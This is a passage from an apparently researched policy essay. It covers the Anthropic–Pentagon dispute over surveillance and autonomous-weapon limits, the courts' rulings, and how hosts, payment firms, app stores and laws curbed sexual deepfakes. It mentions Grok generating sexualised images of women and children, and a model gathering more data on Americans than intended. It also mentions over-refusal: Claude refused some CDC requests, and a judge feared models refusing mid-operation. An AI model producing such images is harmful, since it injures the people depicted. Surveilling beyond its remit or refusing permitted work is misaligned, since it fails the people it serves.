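Officials also had a practical objection. One told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that the two categories had a lot of grey area and that the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because a commander under attack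 can't wait for a software supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also raised a concern about rights, arguing that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

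Anthropic's reliability argument is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's position than its argument about rights. A manufacturer knows how its product fails and can reasonably decline to sell it for a job it does badly, although the military also tests each model before using it. On rights, Anthropic wanted to forbid some things that the law might allow. For example, an agency might buy commercial data on millions of Americans and have a model search it. The Pentagon would answer that Congress should change the law if it dislikes the result, but Anthropic worried that the capability would arrive before Congress acted.

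Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but he also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. A supplier's refusal isn't a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. In February 2026, however, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal mattered more than an ordinary supplier's would have.

### How the Pentagon punished the refusal

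Relations worsened after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the military had used the model in the raid, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

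On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

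The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers from sensitive systems. One of them defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. In a memorandum justifying the decision, Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its statements to the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. Asking is one of the few ways a company can check how a customer uses its model when it can't see that use itself.

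Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. In court, the company said that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. It also said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a company suing over its losses has reason to estimate high. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures at issue in her case, so the full loss never had time to occur.

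### Seven months to replace Claude

In February a senior official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. The other three companies already supplied models for unclassified work and had lifted the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A source said xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level.

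OpenAI announced a classified agreement on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon reached classified-network deals with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The Pentagon said it would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use".

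According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael estimated on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. This is the best available measure of the change. Palantir's Maven system, which analyses intelligence data, had switched months earlier. On 5 October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, though sources said Claude was in use a week earlier.

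The migration therefore took a little over seven months, about one month longer than Trump had allowed. The official who expected difficulty was right that it wouldn't be quick, but the Pentagon still replaced its only supplier in less than a year, despite having classified networks and deeply embedded software. Michael didn't explain whether the 90% referred to users, tasks or systems, and nobody outside the government can check the figure.

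The quality of the substitutes is also hard to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the failed negotiations and was not a neutral source. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

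Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers on its classified networks, the Pentagon could much more quickly replace the next company that refuses, and each of those companies presumably knows this.

### Replacing a supplier and replacing a use

Michael's 90% can't be read as a leakage rate, because leakage includes only refused uses, and most of the work that moved was probably work Anthropic had been willing to do, such as analysing foreign intelligence.

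Suppose the military ran 1,000 permitted tasks a month on Claude and wanted to run ten more that Anthropic's two limits ruled out. If all 1,000 permitted tasks move to ChatGPT and Grok, Anthropic has lost its customer, but leakage could still be anywhere from zero to 100%, because it depends only on what happens to the other ten. If the military had never wanted those ten, there would have been no refused demand to leak.

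The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. If this is true, N in the formula was zero for both uses, and Anthropic's limits were not preventing anything at the time.

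The dispute could still have mattered to both sides. The Pentagon may have objected to the precedent or to arguing over borderline cases, and Anthropic may have wanted protection against future officials with different intentions. A statement of intent in 2026 is weak evidence of what the military will do in 2030, and it is hard to verify because any such use would probably be classified.

No public record shows that the Pentagon has used a replacement model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Because of military secrecy, the lack of a record is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened. But the change of suppliers alone doesn't show that the uses Anthropic refused to allow took place.

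### The limits in OpenAI's contract

The new suppliers' terms partly determine whether those uses could move to another supplier. OpenAI published parts of its agreement on 28 February and an amendment on 2 March. It said it had three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are nearly the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI claimed its contract protected them better.

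| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's published account |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't access after delivery | In the cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
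| How the company can check | No direct view of use | OpenAI's own classifiers and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic's ban was unconditional, while OpenAI's applies only where another rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen the restrictions. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date. But the clause about human control has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force.

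The amendment restricts surveillance more than the original contract did. It covers commercially acquired personal data, which may be the most important gap in existing law, and OpenAI says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. That wording doesn't obviously cover one of Amodei's concerns, that a model might collect more about Americans than anyone had intended.

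OpenAI's technical controls could matter more than the contract's wording. If OpenAI does run the safeguards on its own servers, it can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic couldn't do. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract doesn't provide. This argument is reasonable for a drone that loses its connection, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable link to a data centre, where OpenAI would have to depend on its classifiers and staff.

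Critics doubted that OpenAI's safeguards would work. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business, called them "safety theater" in a message to employees that the press obtained. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, an article from March 2026, objected that OpenAI was asking the public to trust it without offering proof.

The contract documents released in September settle only part of this disagreement. Biddle reports that they include one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but many pages are heavily redacted and the government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other companies. The documents do show close cooperation, since all four of the July 2025 agreements provide for the military and the company to exchange information with each other.

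*Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less often. This need not contradict OpenAI's account, since the request doesn't show what the company delivered. Fewer refusals may also be harmless. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Still, a customer that asks for fewer refusals will sometimes be in conflict with a developer that relies on its safeguards to enforce a contract. Neither OpenAI's post nor the released documents show how often its safeguards have blocked a military request.

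OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to end the contract. After Anthropic's experience, that would take some courage.

### What the courts decided about punishing a refusal

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts, because the laws behind them send cases to different places. The courts reached opposite results.

Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on 27 August. The central question was whether the government had punished the company for its public statements, which would violate the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials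 were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The order did not protect Anthropic's contract. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the additional penalties.

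On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerns a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech".

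Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, but that doesn't fully answer the concern, because a model's training alone can lead it to refuse a request. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the opinion, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. In Lin's case, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

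Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

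For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Anthropic's refusal fairly clearly means that its own model won't carry out mass surveillance or autonomous killing for the Pentagon, which is what a company wants if its aim is to avoid complicity. But Anthropic also lost all the military work that its restrictions permitted.

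The effect on other companies' terms is harder to judge. Anthropic's stand may have made limits easier to obtain. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and it added the clause on purchased data three days after Anthropic's blacklisting, when the subject was in the news. But the fight may also have made limits harder to obtain, since one person told Axios that it was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three companies. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

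A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have been much harder to get around in February. OpenAI said that several leading companies generally shared its red lines, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all three had insisted on Anthropic's wording, the Pentagon would have had to rely mainly on xAI, whose model wasn't yet on the classified networks. It might still have switched, but the migration would probably have been slower or the results worse. A threat to blacklist three of the four leading suppliers would also have been less believable, because carrying it out would have hurt the Pentagon.

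Joint refusals have weaknesses too. The government could have tried to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act, and companies that coordinate their terms may face an antitrust investigation, as the soy traders did. OpenAI and Google had already loosened their limits on military work, so they might not have joined a refusal.

The ten-firm game described earlier assumed that the buyer only takes its business elsewhere. Each firm originally earned 10 from the forbidden use, and membership had to be worth at least 23.5 to hold a group of seven together. If the buyer also fines every signatory 100, membership has to be worth at least 123.5. If firms expect the courts to strike down the fine half the time, it has to be worth at least 73.5, about three times the original figure.

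A company may also have to bear the penalty while the courts consider it. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. A company that depends more on government contracts than Anthropic does would find such a wait harder to survive.

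The size of that penalty now depends largely on the appeals court. If Lin's reasoning prevails, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms mainly risks losing the Pentagon as a customer. If the panel's ruling stands, the company's technology may also be excluded from other contractors' military products, and companies that share Anthropic's objections will have a strong reason to accept the "all lawful uses" clause.

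## Model hosts, payment firms and law: the case of sexual deepfakes

The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to get around one developer's use restriction. But other powerful parties can strengthen a restriction, even one the developer cannot enforce. Sexual deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent, are probably the best case to examine. Researchers have counted the models and images and recorded some of what happened after companies and governments intervened.

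### How a control point works

A control point is a party other than the developer that many users must go through and that can refuse to serve them. The developer of an open-weight image model can't see who runs it or stop them. But most people download a derivative from a website that hosts models, or pay for an app, rather than making their own derivative. The app's owner in turn needs a payment firm, a web host and perhaps a place in Apple's or Google's app store. Any of these companies can refuse service without having to prove that the developer owns a copyright in the weights.

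Suppose 1,000 people a month want a derivative made for a forbidden use, and 800 of them would get it from one website. If the website deletes the model and 30% of those 800 find another copy, the deletion stops 560 people a month. If 90% find another copy, it stops 80. In the leakage formula, the website supplies the enforcement (b) that the developer lacks, but the result still depends on L. A control point is therefore most useful when it is hard to replace. Card networks are harder to replace than model hosts, because a file can be stored in hundreds of places and a business that wants to take card payments has only a few networks to choose from.

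The company also has to recognise the forbidden use. A host can read a model's name and description but can't see how people use it after download. A payment firm sees even less, so it may refuse a whole category of business, including some that is lawful.

### Stable Diffusion and the models of real people

Stability AI and its partners released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under an OpenRAIL licence. The licence forbade using the model to break the law, exploit children, or defame or harass others. It didn't specifically mention sexual images of adults made without their consent, although the ban on harassment would cover most of them.

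Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that an OpenRAIL licence ends if the user breaks its terms. But the user still has the model file, and the terms weaken further as people build on one another's derivatives, a process called licence drift.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the public derivatives built to depict particular individuals. They began with Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, and collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

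They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons.

Hawkins and colleagues apply the term "deepfake" to all of these models, whether or not anyone meant them for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% with more explicit terms. But Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that purpose, and the share of models meant for it is probably higher than the tags suggest. As with the altered language models, the download total is a poor measure of harm.

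The subjects included a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and later evidence suggests that ordinary people are now frequent targets. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from one section of the anonymous forum 4chan in early 2026. Their software identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, and 55.8% of them depicted non-celebrities.

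Earlier research had put that share at 4.7%, but a major site in that research accepted only deepfakes of celebrities, so the comparison probably exaggerates the change. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people was also right only 88% of the time in a test. Even so, thousands of these images evidently showed private individuals.

Cui and colleagues also used a commercial detection tool to estimate which models people had used. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open model from Alibaba. Wan's developers had reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but that didn't prevent this use.

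The harm extends beyond the forum. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav et al., 2026) reports that since 2023 pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have made such images of classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), victims suffer psychological, financial and reputational damage, and some withdraw from life online. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook.

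### What happened to the models that hosts deleted

By late 2024, the two main hosts had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited sexual portrayals of real people but allowed models of real people if the pictures advertising them weren't sexual. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, 18.5% of Civitai models and 3.8% of Hugging Face models depicted identifiable people.

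Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of this gap, but the two sites attract different users, and the team selected models differently on each. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 such models, which suggests that it mostly waited for complaints.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to recreate a real person's likeness. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors, and reports that people then organised to archive more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier. More copies may exist elsewhere, so a seventh is at best a rough minimum for the share that survived.

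When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they were deleted. A host that announces a ban in advance gives users time to save copies.

Cui and colleagues found some of the deleted models still circulating in 2026. Forum members had shared working links to 1,451 openly sexual models, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models in that archive, 63.0% had been deleted from their original host at least once.

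The team counted only links that still worked, so a model that had vanished completely couldn't appear in the sample. The finding shows that deletion often fails to destroy a model, but 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive, which can't be estimated from this sample.

Medeiros and colleagues looked for signs that activity had moved to 4chan after Civitai's ban. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly there in July and August 2025, which they call "possible displacement". This is weak evidence because their data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so it has no pre-ban level for comparison.

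Many of the models seem to have moved from a popular website to places that fewer people know about. Civitai had an estimated 25–30 million visits a month in 2023, so its ban probably stopped many casual users from coming across these models. Committed users could still get them. No study appears to have compared the total number of images before and after the ban, which would show how much good it did.

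The ban also helped celebrities more than other people. Almost all the models of particular people shared on the forum depicted famous women. But most of the images there were of private individuals, who get little protection from the removal of celebrity models.

### Payment firms, app stores and web services

Civitai's case suggests that payment firms can get a host to change its policies after it has resisted other pressure. Researchers and journalists had criticised the site since 2023, but it kept allowing models of real people until its ability to take payments was at risk. New laws arrived at about the same time and may also have contributed to the change.

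In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes and of the tools for making them. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, take in more than $36 million. Losing card payments would hurt these businesses, although some also accept cryptocurrency. Payment bans would make little difference on forums where people exchange images for free.

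Companies that keep websites running may have even more influence. An audit of 85 nudify sites in 2025 found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. If these three companies refused to serve nudify sites, most of the sites would have to find other providers at once.

In 2018 Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a site called Mr.DeepFakes, which grew to more than 650,000 users. In May 2025 a service provider permanently withdrew from that site, which shut down and said it had lost data. The withdrawal seems to have destroyed at least part of a collection, rather than just moving the community as Reddit's ban had. But the 24,105 images and videos from early 2026 show that many people were still making this material nine months later.

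App stores can restrict services that depend on mobile phones. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make women in photographs appear undressed or nearly so. Together the apps had been downloaded 705 million times, though many of those downloads may have been for other uses. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Some customers could presumably switch to websites, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

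Apple also put pressure on xAI, a large AI developer. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could have blocked these requests on its own servers.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image feature on its social network to paying users, but journalists found that people could still use it for free on Grok's website and app. NBC News later reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store. A control point such as an app store can therefore also be useful when a developer can enforce a restriction but has been slow to do so.

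Some officials and companies have sued nudify services directly. In June 2025, San Francisco's city attorney announced that the office had shut down ten such websites, and Meta sued the company behind a network of nudify apps. The lawsuits removed or threatened some suppliers, but customers still had dozens of others. In July, Indicator, the publication that audited the 85 sites, reported that the industry was still reaching millions of people.

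### The singing Xi Jinping and private censorship

Hugging Face's content policy allows it to remove material that violates "an applicable License". In principle, the developer of an open-weight model could ask Hugging Face to remove a forbidden derivative instead of suing the person who built it. But Hugging Face would then decide what the licence means and which violations matter.

Gorwa and Veale report that in 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently produced audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of the underlying voice software. But similar singing models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to a headline in the technology publication 404 Media.

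It isn't clear who wanted the model removed. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the request. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company disclosed more of the record and said the rights holder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale found no proof of official pressure. But Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar programs in 2021, citing Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

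A licence term can thus be used for private censorship. Satire of a national leader is lawful in many countries, and a court in one of them would probably not ban it because of a vague sentence in a software licence, but Hugging Face could remove the model without going to court. It also accepts any licence an uploader chooses, so whoever writes a popular component can add a ban on almost anything and hope the host will enforce it.

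The same worry applies to payment firms on a larger scale. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing, citing scrutiny from its payment processors. Many of those games broke no law. Their makers had no contract with the payment companies and no obvious way to appeal.

Better procedures can correct some mistakes. In 2020 GitHub removed a program for downloading videos after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after public protests and legal advice, and created a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints. GitHub also publishes the full text of government takedown requests, which lets outsiders notice a pattern of political removals.

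The risk of censorship is a reason to keep rules on sexual deepfakes narrow, not to go without them. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent protects an identifiable victim and prevents little legitimate expression, whereas a ban on "political activities" can cover almost any public argument. Even the narrower rule can block legitimate uses when a host applies it to models. Someone may want a model of an actor for a nonsexual parody, and Civitai's 2025 ban removed those models too.

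### Laws against the images and the tools

Legislators have begun to ban sexual deepfakes directly, an approach Henderson and Lemley prefer to relying on licence terms. Most of these laws still target the people who make or share the images, and far fewer cover the tools used to make them.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 prohibits publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Removal can limit the damage, but the victim first has to find the image and report it.

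Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly regulated technology companies. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make forbidden material, so it could apply to a derivative built for abuse but probably not to a general image model. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of a tool that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. That law could apply to the developer of a general model, though a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable when users can remove the safeguards.

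In May 2026 Minnesota passed a ban on nudification services. The law prohibits anyone who controls a website or app from nudifying images for users or letting users do it themselves. Ding and colleagues point out that the law doesn't cover the models themselves. It could close a commercial service in Minnesota without affecting someone who runs a model at home.

In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake has been a crime since January 2024, and creating one has been a crime since February 2026. The government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools. Medeiros and colleagues argue that even laws against creating the images, such as Britain's, do not deter the people who distribute the tools.

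A 2024 European Union directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the publication of sexual deepfakes. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and national governments both supported amending the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make them. Such a ban can keep a product off the European market, but people can run a copy of Stable Diffusion on a private computer without anyone having to sell it.

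It is too early to know how well the newest of these laws work. Both studies of 4chan ended before the American rule requiring removal within 48 hours took effect. In data Medeiros and colleagues collected from June to November 2025, many forum members knew about the laws but didn't seem worried.

Some experienced members moved their most extreme material to encrypted messaging groups, which one of them believed weren't "technically covered in the law". Fewer strangers will see an image in a private group, which helps the victim somewhat, but the victim is also less likely to discover it.

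### Export controls before and after release

Governments can also try to control the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Access resumed on 1 July.

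The directive was a new use of export law. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as "unprecedented", and lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The order still took effect very quickly because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. It also cut off American customers the government did not want to exclude.

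No such order could have switched off Stable Diffusion. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Before release, the developer is an obvious chokepoint, because a government can order it not to publish. After release, the government has to turn to other parties, such as the companies that make the chips large models run on or those that host the models.

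Chip controls would do very little about sexual deepfakes, because people can run the image models on ordinary home computers. The controls could slow a foreign laboratory that wants to train a large model or serve it to millions of people. Export controls also concern foreigners, while many of the people who make these images live in the same country as their victims. An article in Just Security makes the general point that export controls on open models do little about misuse at home.

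Some American officials nevertheless considered broad restrictions on open-weight models in 2026, mainly because of the dispute over Chinese companies copying American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

One argument against a blanket ban is that businesses and researchers can adapt open models cheaply, and a ban would take these models away from everyone to stop the minority of uses that are harmful. A ban might not stop those uses either. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. American developers would then refuse everyone, but L in the leakage formula would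 be high.

This argument is strong for general language models, because Chinese developers already offer good substitutes, but it is weaker for a new and dangerous ability that no open model has yet.

Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He instead supports controlling exports of powerful chips, preventing large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. The first two measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors. Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

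Others without the same commercial interest take a similar position on testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, recommends mandatory safety testing for all models, including Chinese ones. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

A requirement like this might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections either way. Those protections would also make it harder for an official to block a model for political reasons.

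Before a developer releases an image model, testers could check how easily people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of a real person, and a regulator could require changes while the developer still holds the only copy. This might make future models safer than Stable Diffusion was in 2022. But people who prefer the old model can keep using it, so the benefit would depend on how much more convincing the new models' images are.
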